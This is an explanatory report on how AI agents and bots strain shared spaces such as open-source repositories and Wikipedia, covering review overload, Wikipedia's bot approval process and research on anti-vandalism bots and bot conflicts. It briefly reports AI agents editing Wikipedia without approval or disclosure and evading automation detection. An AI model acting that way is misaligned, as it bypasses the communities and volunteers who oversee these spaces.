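# How AI agents should behave in shared online spaces edited by strangers

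## What is a shared editing space, and why do AI agents strain it?

On 3 September 2026 one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours on Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data. A pull request is a proposed change to a code repository, and it stays open until one of the project's maintainers accepts or refuses it. Lamb (2026), writing from the maintainers' side in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, reports that the project's open pull requests rose from about 300 over the summer to 500 by mid-October. On some days the automated tests, which used to start within a minute or two, waited more than seven hours for a free machine. Lamb believes that most of the new requests came from short prompts to AI coding tools and that few people checked the results carefully before sending them. Lamb does not suspect malice, since a prompt like "find and fix bugs in open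 source projects" sounds helpful even though it creates more work for reviewers.

### Works and worlds that strangers can change

DataFusion is a shared space, meaning a lasting online work or world that many strangers can change. Wikis, code repositories, drawing canvases and online games are shared spaces too, but they handle strangers' changes differently. On a wiki such as Wikipedia, an edit usually appears at once, and other editors check it afterwards and undo it if they object. In a code repository, a stranger submits a change as a pull request, which maintainers check before accepting. On r/place, a canvas that the forum site Reddit first opened in 2017, an account could colour one tile and then had to wait some minutes before colouring another. Each tile kept its colour until somebody painted over it, though the canvas was open only for days, so it fits "lasting" loosely. In an online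 game, players gather goods, trade and earn game money in a world that continues after they log off, and what they gather and sell changes supplies and prices for other players.

In all of these, a change remains after the person who made it leaves, and people who had no say in it live with the result.

The scarce resource depends on the space. Wikis and repositories run short of review capacity, which is the number of contributions the people who look after them can check in a given time. Repositories and games can run short of server capacity, as DataFusion did with its seven-hour test queue. A canvas has a fixed area, and each tile shows one colour at a time. In a game, the money can lose value. A program that collects coins all night adds to the supply, so each coin buys less unless the game's designers remove coins elsewhere. Gold farming, which is collecting game money or goods to sell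 for real money, gives people a reason to run such programs.

### Why attention runs out and text does not

Economists call something a common-pool resource when it is hard to keep people out of it and one person's use leaves less for everyone else. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) sorts goods by those two properties. Irrigation systems and libraries have both. A sunset is a public good because it is hard to keep people from seeing it, and one person's viewing leaves no less for others. Doughnuts are private goods because they are easy to withhold and can be eaten only once. A country club can keep people out but loses little when one more member uses it. Common-pool resources suffer congestion and overuse unless somebody sets and enforces limits. *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009) treats both properties as matters of degree and classes knowledge as a public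 good.

By that test, an encyclopedia article or a piece of open-source code is a public good, because use does not wear it out. *Sustaining Open Data as a Digital Common* (2022) goes further and argues that open software and open data improve with use, because the more users there are, the more likely it is that one of them will repair a fault.

The attention of the people who check contributions does get used up. Nadia Eghbal argued in *Working in Public*, a 2020 book on how people maintain open-source software, that "what the commons actually manages is not code but attention". *The Commons Is Not the Code* (Sampson, 2020), a mailing-list post that quotes the passage, adds that nobody can use up the code, so if open-source projects suffer something like a tragedy of the commons, its cause lies elsewhere. The phrase comes from the biologist Garrett Hardin, who in 1968 imagined herders on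 a shared pasture. Each herder keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so they all add animals until the grass is gone. A maintainer who spends an hour on one pull request can't spend it on another, and *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) treats reviewers' time and expertise as the shared resource being depleted.

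The fit is not perfect. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) points out that contributors to Linux, the open-source operating system, extract nothing from the code. They add to it, and sometimes they add bugs, much as a factory adds pollutants to a river. The extraction and pollution comparisons seem compatible, since a bad change uses up reviewers' attention if they catch it and stays in the code as pollution if they miss it. Tired reviewers presumably miss more. Pollution is the better comparison for game money, because the harm comes from new coins entering the game world.

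"Hard to keep people out" also needs a qualification, because a repository, unlike a fishery, is easy to close to outsiders. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, left pull requests open to outsiders by default for 18 years. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that projects such as Flue and tldraw now refuse all pull requests from outsiders. This protects the reviewers, but it also means that strangers can no longer change the work directly, which was the point of a shared space. The hard problem is to prevent a flood of contributions while still letting strangers contribute.

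### Bots, assisted editing and AI agents

Software has long edited these spaces; the first Wikipedia bot dates from 2002. A bot is a program that makes changes automatically by fixed rules. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot generally needs no human decisions after launch. The policy distinguishes this from assisted editing, in which a slower tool finds or prepares a change and a person decides whether to make it.

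An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through software tools. An agent told to improve a project's documentation might read the repository, rewrite the files it judges weakest, open a pull request and answer the reviewer's comments. The operator is the person or organisation that runs a bot or an AI agent and is responsible for what it does.

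The same software can assist an editor or act on its own. A programmer who asks an agent for a patch, reads it, corrects it and submits it is doing something close to assisted editing. If the programmer leaves the agent running overnight with permission to submit, nobody has decided on any particular change. LLVM, a large open-source compiler project, bases its policy on this distinction. Contributors may use any tool they like, but they must read everything a language model produces before asking anyone else to review it, and they remain its authors.

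One advantage of fixed rules was that other people could examine them beforehand. Editors who know that a bot corrects one misspelling can roughly predict its next thousand edits. An agent instead chooses what to do case by case. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier bots as deterministic programs with a single simple function, and agents as systems that can weigh options, adapt their strategy and evade the measures that sites use to detect automation.

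Pattison and colleagues argue that a person entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to send an agent instead, and that a platform should restrict agents only to address concrete harms, by the least restrictive means. This is persuasive for comparing prices or cancelling a subscription. It applies less easily to a wiki or a repository, where the agent takes up the time of volunteers who never agreed to deal with it. The custom of letting anybody contribute also developed when a person could write only so much in an evening. Even under Pattison and colleagues' principle, contributions arriving faster than reviewers can check them look like a concrete harm.

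### What changes when an agent contributes

Speed is the most visible difference, but also the least new. Lsjbot, a rule-based program by Sverker Johansson, had produced 2.7 million Wikipedia articles by 2014. Its articles followed a pattern, so a reader could learn something about the rest by checking a sample. But twelve pull requests from an agent may change unrelated parts of a program, and each needs its own check. Conversation speeds up too. In an earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026), Lamb describes contributors who send ten or more pull requests in a day, and review comments that get what look like unedited machine replies within minutes.

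AI agents also strain shared spaces through their numbers. One operator can run many agents at once, and even unconnected operators can crowd a space because they run the same models on the same targets. Baltes and colleagues give the example of the Linux kernel's security list, where different people used the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". Each person may have sent a single, accurate report, so telling each of them to be moderate would not have helped much.

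AI agents strain shared editing spaces mainly by making contributions much easier to produce than to check. Writing a change used to take work, which kept numbers down without anyone having to set a limit. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) quotes the maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, who called this "natural effort-based backpressure" when they introduced their AI policy and said that agents had eliminated it. LLVM's maintainers also recall that projects would often review anything a newcomer sent, because making the effort to send it was a sign that the person might stay.

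When contributions take little effort to produce, they can arrive faster than reviewers can check them, even if each one is decent. If a project's reviewers can spare 40 hours a week between them and a careful check takes an hour, they can clear 40 contributions a week. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 every week. The effort of writing contributions used to limit how many arrived. Baltes and colleagues cite a team that received 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, or five per reviewer.

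Two developments may ease this strain. First, contributions are getting better. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to that terminal library now involve AI, and says that AI fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. Better work should take less time to check. Second, AI can do some of the checking. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), which looks at GitHub's Copilot reviewer, notes that machine review handles large volumes at almost no extra cost per submission, although a human maintainer still decides whether to merge. Baltes and colleagues respond that as long as a person must check any part of each contribution, total review time rises with the number of contributions. That seems right, but it would not apply to a project that let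 machines decide what to merge. Lamb, writing in December 2026, is not ready to do that because much AI-generated code still arrives "correct" but solves the wrong problem.

DataFusion was short of capacity for both testing and reviewing. The maintainers cut the test queue back to minutes by running the tests on contributors' own GitHub allowance. They could not shift reviewing to contributors in the same way, because the project needs someone who understands the system to judge the changes.

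Finally, the operator may be absent or unknown. A reviewer who comments on a person's work can hope that the person learns from it, or at least stops. If nobody is reading, the comment achieves neither. Often the reviewer cannot tell whether a person is there. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, describes TomWikiAssist, an account from March 2026, as a "suspected bot". Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that contributors had disclosed using AI in 14% of the pull requests that maintainers flagged as low-quality AI output. This sample leans towards bad behaviour, and some maintainers flagged on a hunch, so the figure describes the contributions that trouble reviewers most rather than AI users in general.

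### Restraint, disclosure and rate limits

Maintainers tend to describe this as a problem of conduct. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* sorted the complaints in a set of documents about AI agents and software collaboration. Review capacity was the most common complaint overall, appearing in 35 documents. But maintainers raised unsettled norms for contributing in all nine of the documents they wrote, accountability in seven, and sheer volume or infrastructure in none.

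The norms they and others have proposed fall into three kinds. One is restraint, which means that an agent should leave some things undone, including things it could do well. LLVM's maintainers forbid using AI tools on issues labelled as good first tasks for newcomers, because these issues are seldom urgent and exist to help people learn. They also have a more general "golden rule", which asks people to send only work whose benefit to the project outweighs the effort of reviewing it. *You can contribute if you* (2026) recommends limiting the scope of a change and discussing it before submission, two forms of restraint that a maintainer can check.

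Disclosure means telling the others in a shared space that an account is automated and who operates it. LLVM has a narrower rule, under which contributors label work with substantial machine-generated content to make reviewing easier. Baltes and colleagues would ask contributors to name their AI tools, but they concede that nobody can verify the answers. They therefore want the same evidence of testing from every contributor, whatever that contributor discloses.

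A rate limit caps how many actions an account or operator may take in a given time. The compulsory wait on r/place, called a cooldown, is one form. DataFusion's maintainers use a similar limit, allowing each outside contributor three open pull requests. A contributor who reaches the limit can open another only after someone merges, closes or withdraws an earlier one, so the contributor's pace depends on the reviewers' pace rather than on a fixed waiting period. But caps like this count accounts, so an operator with twenty accounts can have sixty requests open unless the maintainers know that the accounts belong together.

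## How does Wikipedia decide which bots may edit?

In 2002 a program called Rambot used United States census data to write short Wikipedia articles, starting the vast majority of the encyclopedia's articles on American towns, cities and counties. Wikipedia has allowed bots since that year if people approve and supervise them, and the English-language edition has developed a detailed procedure for deciding which ones may run.

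Anyone repeating Rambot's run would now need approval first. The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy requires it for any large-scale automated or semi-automated creation of pages meant for readers. The rule initially covered only articles, but editors later extended it to portals, files and most visible categories. They never settled what "large-scale" means, though nobody opposed a suggestion of "anything more than 25 or 50". Since a community discussion in 2022, each mass-created article must also cite at least one source that plausibly gives its subject substantial, independent coverage, unless the subject qualifies for an article on other grounds. The policy also suggests slower methods, such as keeping new pages in a side area until human editors have reviewed each one and moved it into public view. Operators who do this still need approval but may win support more easily.

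Editors hold a bot to a high standard before letting it edit, because it can work far faster than a person, each of its edits gets less scrutiny, and a malfunction can cause severe disruption.

### What the operator has to show

The operator must show that the bot is harmless and useful, does not waste resources, and performs only tasks that editors have agreed on. Wikipedians call this agreement consensus, and they reach it through open discussion rather than by counting votes. The bot must also follow Wikipedia's other policies and leave an informative summary with each edit.

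Harmlessness matters more for a bot than for a person because a bot repeats its mistake on every page it visits until somebody notices. A bot's edits should also be useful because people spend time looking at even the useless ones. Every edit adds a line to a page's history and can show up on the watchlists of editors who follow that page.

For that reason, a bot should not usually make purely cosmetic edits, which change a page's underlying text without affecting readers, tools such as screen readers, or the running of the encyclopedia. It may include cosmetic changes in an edit that also does something substantive. The policy discourages undoing a cosmetic edit that would have been acceptable as part of a larger one, because undoing it is also a cosmetic edit. An editor who notices such an edit should tell the bot's operator instead.

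To protect the servers, the resource rule says that an operator who needs a large part of Wikipedia's content must download a prepared copy of the database rather than have the bot request pages one by one. All but the most urgent bots should also run slowly enough for people to review their edits.

Bots need advance consensus because they can make thousands of edits based on one person's preference before anyone who disagrees can object. Without that consensus, objectors would have to undo all those edits or accept them.

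The policy also restricts context-sensitive changes, which would normally need human attention. Correcting spelling is one example, because an apparent misspelling may be somebody's name or part of a quotation that should keep the error. An unsupervised bot may make such changes if editors agree to the task and the operator can show that no false positives will arise, for instance by running the bot once through a complete list of changes drawn up beforehand. Otherwise, the community must agree to let the bot run unsupervised, as it may do for a bot that reverts vandalism at an error rate editors have accepted. Bots should not assign people to categories at all, and before a bot adds a sensitive category to articles, a person should check the list of pages it might affect.

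It isn't always clear which restriction applies. *Bot policy/Archive 25* (2011), an archive of the policy's talk page, records a dispute over a bot called Yobot, which replaced the codes for Greek letters with the letters themselves. Readers saw no difference, but an editor working on the underlying text might mistake a lone capital alpha for a Latin A. Jc3s5h, the editor who objected, called the change context-sensitive. Another editor, Hellknowz, thought it was better classed as cosmetic but agreed that bots should not make it. The policy's 2024 text lists such changes as context-sensitive wherever the letter would be hard to identify while editing.

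### From request to decision

A bot's operator first files a public approval request that precisely describes one or more tasks. The Bot Approvals Group then decides on the request. Its members are volunteers with technical skill and experience of Wikipedia whom the community has approved.

Wikipedia examines the operator's record early. Operators should be editors in good standing with experience of the kind of task they propose. The site's *Not ready to be a bot operator*, an advice page for unsuccessful applicants, sets no specific minimum, but explains that experienced editors may close a request early if the applicant doesn't know Wikipedia's processes and norms well enough. This spares everyone a full investigation of the bot's benefits. It seems reasonable even when the program is good, because the operator will later have to recognise the bot's mistakes and explain its correct edits.

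The archived request for *Full date unlinking bot* is an example of a precise task. Its operator, Harej, proposed to remove links from full dates, those with a day, month and year. The bot would run automatically and continuously, and Harej estimated that it would change more than 650,000 articles. Harej linked to the bot's PHP source code and confirmed that it would stay off pages marked as closed to it. As evidence of consensus, Harej cited a page on which editors had agreed that articles should not link full dates unless the dates were germane to the subject, as in articles about dates themselves. Because a bot can't judge case by case whether a date is germane, as a person can, it needs a rule, and publishing the code let other editors see which rule Harej had chosen.

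Other editors and members of the group may then comment and ask questions. They often ask the operator to notify people whose work the bot would affect, because agreements reached by a few editors on a little-read page have frequently caused controversy once the wider community noticed. In *Bots/Requests for approval/CopyPatrolBot* (2024), for example, one editor called in two people who worked on copyright issues.

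Next, a member of the group will typically approve a short trial. The policy sets no standard size, so the group can fit the trial to the bot. CopyPatrolBot got 30 days, after which its operator was to report back. In *DeltaQuadBot 8* (2020), a request for a bot to help with appeals from blocked users, the operator asked to make test edits during development, because some might accidentally be disruptive. The reviewer agreed and set no time limit, noting that the applicant was a trusted bot operator and a former member of the committee that settles Wikipedia's hardest disputes. The permission covered only development, and the bot would need another trial before approval.

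During a trial, the operator must supervise the bot, review its edits and repair its mistakes. The editor Hellknowz made this duty explicit in the policy in February 2012, after a couple of approval requests in which nobody fixed the bot's mistakes until the Approvals Group pointed them out. Even then, the repairs took a while. If a trial uncovers problems, the group can order a longer one.

The group can then approve or decline the task. Operators sometimes withdraw their requests, and the group may mark a stale request as expired. It may also skip the trial and quickly approve a simple, uncontroversial task or decline a type of task that editors commonly reject. The group approved Harej's request.

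After approval, a bureaucrat (an editor who can grant certain account rights) gives the account a bot flag. The flag relaxes some of the software's technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes. Otherwise, a bot working through 650,000 articles would crowd everyone else's edits out of that list. Hiding the edits also means that fewer people will notice a mistake by chance, which is a good reason to review a bot carefully before granting the flag.

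### What approval permits

The policy quotes an editor called Headbomb, who compares approval to a driving licence. Someone who drives without one can get into trouble however well they drive, and having one is no excuse for speeding or running people over.

A bot's approval covers only particular tasks, so it is more limited than a driving licence, which lets its holder go anywhere. An operator whose bot archives old discussions for one group of editors may change how old a discussion must be before the bot archives it, without new approval. To archive another group's discussions, the operator should probably file a new request, which may be approved quickly. A bot with permission to remove deleted categories from articles needs further approval to remove deleted files.

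The bot works from its own account, whose name should show that it is automated, usually by ending in "Bot". Its user page must prominently identify the operator's account. The bot may edit only while logged in, so that other editors can trace its work to someone responsible. The separate account also lets editors stop a faulty bot without blocking its operator.

The operator must repair any damage the bot causes and answer questions about it promptly and civilly. An operator can offer email or a GitHub page as an extra channel, but these don't replace discussion on Wikipedia, since email can compromise a user's anonymity and GitHub requires another account. The operator should not use the bot's account to reply to messages about it. Many operators provide a stop button that other editors can press.

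If a bot causes serious trouble, editors should try its stop button, then talk to the operator, and ask an administrator for a block if the matter is urgent or there is no button. Administrators may block a bot that runs without approval or outside its terms. Editors can also reopen an approval on the bots noticeboard, which may lead to new conditions, loss of the bot flag or loss of permission for a task. Approval lapses, after a week's notice, if both the bot and its operator have been inactive for two years. The Approvals Group has no authority over operators, so complaints about an operator's conduct go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute process.

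Some automation needs no approval. Operators may make a very small number of test edits on pages such as the sandbox, which exists for experiments. They may also run a bot on their own user pages if it causes no disruption. Ordinary assisted editing is exempt, as are most scripts that only change how Wikipedia looks or works for one person. However, others may treat an assisted tool as a bot if an editor uses it at high speed, in high volume or with little human involvement. The Approvals Group decides doubtful cases.

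The policy also covers people who edit like bots. If their fast or large-scale edits go against consensus, or contain errors that an attentive person would not make, they must stop or risk a block, whether or not they made the edits by hand. Speed alone is not an offence, especially over a short period. An editor called Anomie explained on the policy's talk page in 2011 that the rule was a response to users whose edits looked like the work of a badly written bot. When others complained, these users derailed the discussion by insisting that they had made every edit by hand.

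### Delay, a small group and trust

The procedure is long for a task as simple as removing links from dates. Requests can take weeks, and sometimes they are overlooked. An editor later asked whether DeltaQuadBot 8 was still in development and remarked that its request seemed never to have appeared on the main list. The usual defence would be that most bot tasks can wait and that the group has a fast route for simple ones. This is persuasive for a job like unlinking dates, because the articles remain readable in the meantime and a mistake across hundreds of thousands of pages would be tedious to repair.

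The defence would weaken if bot requests became as easy to produce as pull requests have. An AI agent can help an operator write both a bot and a plausible request for it. The Approvals Group also has limited review capacity, so it might then face a queue like DataFusion's. Closing requests from inexperienced applicants early would help, but would also turn away some newcomers with good ideas.

The procedure also depends on a small group of volunteers. In 2011, the editor Jc3s5h asked where to settle the Greek-letter question, got no answer for a week, and took the silence to mean that the group refused to decide. Any editor with the right experience can seek to join by posting a nomination and advertising it on several noticeboards. After seven days, a bureaucrat who has not taken part in the discussion closes it. Members who do nothing related to bots for two years must leave, but they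 can reapply.

Later in the same discussion, Jc3s5h asked whether the group's comments on the policy carried more weight than other editors' comments. Another participant answered that the group only carries out the policy. On this view, applicants show the group that a consensus exists, and the group has no special authority to create one. This is formally correct but perhaps understates the group's influence, because its members choose the terms of a trial, decide whether a borderline tool counts as a bot, and judge whether a discussion amounts to consensus.

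Wikipedia's dependence on honest bot operators is harder to fix. In March 2012 an editor suggested that bots could compare how a page looks before and after a proposed edit and skip the edit if nothing had changed. Another editor, Jarry1250, added this check as an option in AutoWikiBrowser, a widely used editing tool. Hellknowz pointed out that an operator could disable it in the tool's source code within minutes. Jarry1250 conceded that the option only removed the excuse that a bad edit could not have been prevented, and added that "we have to trust bot operators, we can't operate like the stasi".

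The policy encourages most operators to publish their code but does not require it. Operators of bots with administrator powers must show their code to administrators or members of the Approvals Group on request. Even published code proves little about what is running on the operator's machine, but this is tolerable because a bot's edits are public and other editors can revert them. A dishonest operator can deceive the reviewers during a trial but would have trouble hiding many bad edits afterwards.

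These checks help only if the operator applies for approval. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that TomWikiAssist, the suspected bot from March 2026, admitted that it had not filed for approval. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that agents run by OpenAI had also tried to edit Wikipedia without following the rules on disclosure and approval. The procedure works best on operators who care about their standing among editors, and someone who sends an agent to Wikipedia for an afternoon may not know about it.

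### Where an AI agent does not fit

The 2024 text of the policy has no rule specifically for language models. *TomWikiAssist*, a March 2026 blog post by The Wikipedian, describes editors disagreeing over whether the rule on bot-like editing already covered AI agents. Some thought it applied regardless of the technology. Others pointed out that an agent can cause concern while editing at a human pace and volume, which the older rules were not designed to detect.

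Speed matters less for whether a bot needs approval than for whether anyone detects it. The definition of a bot in Wikipedia's bot policy covers automated changes that need no human decision after launch, and it sets no minimum speed. An agent that edits unattended therefore appears to need approval even if it makes one edit a day. But when an agent edits that slowly, other editors may have no reason to ask whether it has approval.

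If an operator did apply to run an agent, the first obstacle would be stating the task precisely. Harej could describe the date bot's work in a sentence, and other editors could read the code to see how it would handle exceptions. Reviewers can't learn much about what an agent will change from a task like "Improve articles about economics." The operator could narrow the task to, say, finding dead links and proposing replacements, but the narrower the task, the less reason there is to use an agent rather than an ordinary bot.

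Reviewers also learn less from a trial of an agent than from a trial of a conventional bot. Even for a conventional bot, a small trial leaves a lot of room for error. A bot that gets 6% of its edits wrong has about a 4.5% chance of making 50 edits without a mistake (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045). If reviewers approved it after such a run, it would make about 39,000 mistakes across 650,000 pages.

Reviewers of a rule-based bot may be able to read its rules as well as check the sample of edits. Bad edits of the same kind usually come from one fault. If the bot mishandles dates inside quotations, the operator can correct the rule, search for the affected pages and repair them. An agent might handle 49 quotations properly and rewrite the fiftieth, and the operator couldn't trace the error to a line of code. The operator would then have to look for similar mistakes one edit at a time, so fulfilling the duty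 to repair damage would take far more work.

The trial's result may also become outdated. An operator can make small fixes to an approved bot without asking, on the assumption that a small change to the program makes a small change to its behaviour. But one new sentence in an agent's instructions could alter every edit, and so could a new version of its language model, which the model's supplier might install without the operator's knowledge. An agent's approval should therefore probably apply only to a particular model and set of instructions, with a new trial whenever either changes, though editors would still have to trust the operator to report which version was running.

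The limits on context-sensitive changes pose a more basic problem, because agents are meant to judge context. The exception for a complete list of changes is useless to an agent that decides what to do as it goes along. The exception for an accepted error rate is more promising. ClueBot NG, which has reverted vandalism since 2010, uses a neural network, so nobody can work out its decisions from a list of rules. But it can only revert an edit or leave it alone, and editors can count how often it chooses wrongly. An agent with equally narrow choices could be judged the same way. Deciding what error rate to accept is much harder for an agent that may rewrite a paragraph, merge two articles or start a discussion.

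Other parts of the procedure transfer fairly well to AI agents, because a separate account, a named operator and the power to block don't depend on how a program reaches its decisions. According to The Wikipedian, TomWikiAssist volunteered the full name of its supposed operator, and editors wondered whether the information was accurate and whether anyone was responsible for revealing it. The procedure might have settled who ran the agent before the question arose, since an approved bot's page links to the operator's Wikipedia account from the start. The operator does not have to give a real name.

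A bot's stop button can be a setting on a public page, which the bot checks before each edit and halts if somebody has changed it. For an agent, this check would be safer in the ordinary program that launches it than in the written instructions, which a language model may misread or fail to follow.

The policy also lets some bots take orders from other users if the bot reliably verifies who those users are, their names appear publicly, and they are competent to give the order. An agent that reads discussion pages could end up obeying anyone who writes on them, without any of those safeguards. Its operator would need to separate comments the agent should consider from commands it may obey.

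A request to run an agent that writes articles would probably fail long before reviewers reached these details. Adair reports that editors decided in March 2026 to ban text generated by language models from articles, so the request would lack consensus however well the agent performed in a trial. The ban does not apply to an agent that only looks for dead links, but its operator would still have to explain why the job needs an agent.

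## Did approved bots help or harm Wikipedia?

An approved bot may run for years after a trial lasting weeks, and researchers have used Wikipedia's public record of edits to study the long-term effects. Bots that remove vandalism clearly helped. Bots seldom fought each other, although a well-publicised study suggested otherwise. Having their edits rejected quickly and impersonally probably put off some well-meaning newcomers, but people using semi-automated tools rejected more of these edits than bots did. The benefit was most doubtful for bots that created thousands of articles, especially in editions with few people to maintain the articles.

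### How ClueBot NG catches vandals

In 2006, vandals began inserting references to the cartoon character Squidward across Wikipedia. An administrator called Tawker responded with a bot that checked new edits for suspicious text. Early anti-vandalism bots relied on simple rules and lists of forbidden words. According to *User:ClueBot NG*, the Wikipedia page about their best-known successor, these early bots caught only 5% to 10% of vandalism. They also reverted many good edits, because a word that is abusive in one article may be appropriate in another.

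ClueBot NG instead learns from a large set of edits that people have already labeled as vandalism or good edits. For each word that a new edit adds, it estimates how much more likely vandals are than honest editors to add it. A neural network, a program that learns from examples how to weigh many signals, combines these estimates with other features of the edit into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a set threshold, the bot reverts the edit. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) reports that the bot reverted more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, with a median delay of five seconds.

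A lower threshold catches more vandalism but also reverts more good edits. The developers therefore choose a false-positive rate, the share of good edits they are willing to revert by mistake, and set the threshold to match. During a trial in November 2010, the rate was 0.25% and the bot caught more than half of all vandalism. Its maintainers later lowered the rate to 0.1%, and they say the bot catches about 40% of vandalism at that setting.

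Suppose 100,000 edits include 5,000 acts of vandalism. At the 0.25% setting, the bot wrongly reverts about 238 of the 95,000 good edits and catches at least 2,500 of the bad ones. At 0.1%, it wrongly reverts 95 and catches 2,000. The stricter setting spares about 143 good edits and leaves people at least 500 more acts of vandalism to find.

Whether that is a good trade depends partly on who made the good edits. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), an editor posted two examples of good-faith edits that the bot had reverted. Crispy1989, a developer of the bot, replied that some false positives were inevitable and that most were poor edits with some of the traits of vandalism. If so, these reverts probably did little harm to the articles, but many may have affected newcomers, who presumably make a large share of the clumsy but honest edits.

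ClueBot NG stopped working four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time, which let researchers test its value. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) found that the time it took to revert an edit almost doubled while the bot was down. People and other bots at first reverted a smaller share of the edits made during these outages, but they eventually caught up.

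This is fairly good evidence, because the breakdowns were presumably unrelated to how much vandalism was arriving. However, it covers only one bot on one language edition, and volunteers can cope with a few weeks of extra work more easily than with losing the bot permanently. It also suggests that people would eventually have found most of the vandalism the bot catches. The bot's main benefits are that fewer readers see vandalism and that volunteers can spend their time reviewing edits that need judgement.

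*Revision scoring as a service* (Halfaker, とある白い猫 and He7d3r, 2015) makes the bolder claim that tools of this kind arguably saved Wikipedia from being overwhelmed by its growth in 2006 and 2007. ClueBot NG did not exist then, so any credit belongs to its cruder predecessors, and no study has examined what happened when those earlier bots were down.

### Did the bots fight each other?

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016), in *Even Good Bots Fight*, measured how often bots undid each other's edits in 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. They counted an edit as a revert if it restored an earlier version of the article exactly. Over the decade, bots on the English edition reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while human editors reverted other humans an average of 3 times. The average for bots was 185 on the Portuguese edition and 24 on the German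 one. Reverts between two bots typically came about a month apart, and some exchanges went on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even well-meant bots "may end up in continuous disagreement", and they suspected that bot operators lacked a formal way to coordinate.

The figure of 105 is high mainly because bots make so many edits. In the same data, about 0.2% of bots' edits on the English edition reverted another bot, while 7.9% of human edits reverted another person. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that the disagreements were a small part of what bots did. Most involved bots that maintained links between language editions, and the researchers believed that these conflicts had ended after 2013, when the shared database Wikidata took over the links.

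Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that most of the reverts were disagreements. In one of their examples, the article on relations between Japan and the United States originally had a hyphen in its title. In July 2008 an editor moved the article to a title with a longer dash, and the hyphenated page became a redirect, a page that only sends readers to another one. Two other people each moved the article again later, and each move left the hyphenated page pointing to a title that was now itself a redirect. Bots look for such double redirects and point the first page straight at the article.

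| Date | What a person did | Where the hyphenated page then pointed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Moved the article to a title with a dash | The title with a dash |
| February 2009 | Added spaces around the dash | The title with spaces, after Xqbot updated it |
| September 2009 | Removed the spaces | The title with a dash, after DarknessBot updated it |

DarknessBot's edit restored exactly the text that Xqbot had replaced seven months earlier, so it counts as one bot reverting another. But both bots were running the same code for the same purpose, and each did its job correctly. Any disagreement was between the people who moved the article, and they may only have been following a style guide that changed between the two moves. The last move also produced 24 more "reverts" within minutes, on other pages that redirected to the same article.

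To see how common such cases were, Geiger and Halfaker collected 561,936 bot-on-bot reverts in the articles of seven language editions, from 2001 to 2016. They read individual cases to learn what the bots were doing, sorted the rest by the wording of the bots' edit summaries, and checked random samples by hand. Repairs to redirects and to links between languages made up 95.8% of the reverts. Half of the reverts came at least 62 days after the edit they undid, and in 93.9% of cases the other bot never reverted back on that article. Geiger and Halfaker were confident that about 0.5% of the reverts were real conflicts and put the upper limit at 4%.

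Tsvetkova and colleagues seem to have found the opposite about retaliation. On the English edition, 46% of bot pairs with any reverts between them had reverts in both directions, compared with 9% of human pairs. Both results can be right, because Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across all articles, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at one article at a time. Two bots that repair redirects on thousands of pages will probably each undo some of the other's edits eventually, without either responding to the other.

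The reanalysis has weak points too. A summary records what the operator programmed the bot to announce, which may differ from what the bot did. The 0.5% estimate also counts only repeated exchanges on the same page, and only reverts made within 180 days. It would therefore miss a bot that undid another's work once on each of many pages. Both researchers were long-standing Wikipedians who had worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the site, and might have been inclined to favor its bots. However, they published their data and code, and even at the 4% limit, the great majority of reverts were routine maintenance.

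One of the few real fights between bots began in July 2016, when a bug caused CyberBot II, which was supposed to add archived copies of dead links, to delete parts of references instead. AnomieBOT, which repairs broken references, put them back, and CyberBot II deleted them again. The two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. In its edit summaries, CyberBot II described its edits as "rescuing" sources. After editors complained, CyberBot II's operator switched it off, fixed the bug and explained what had gone wrong.

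A slower conflict lasted from April 2010 to October 2012. Mathbot updated lists of mathematical topics every day and wrote its links in a needlessly long form. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot then lengthened them again. Nobody noticed for over two years, and the fix was easy once somebody did. In both cases, each bot's task was reasonable on its own. Reviewers of an approval request mainly examine one bot's task, so they can easily miss how two bots will interact. Someone then has to notice the loop afterwards and reach an operator who will respond.

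### Newcomers whose edits were rejected

A wasted exchange between two bots does little harm. Rejecting a person's first edit may do more, because Wikipedia needs some newcomers to stay. The number of active editors on the English edition peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. Halfaker and colleagues investigated whether the way Wikipedia rejected edits contributed to the decline.

The researchers drew about 100 new accounts at random from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Coders read each newcomer's first editing session, without seeing its date, and judged whether the person was at least trying to help. Without this step, a rise in reverts might only have meant that more vandals were arriving. The share of newcomers acting in good faith held fairly steady, at around 80%, from 2006 onwards.

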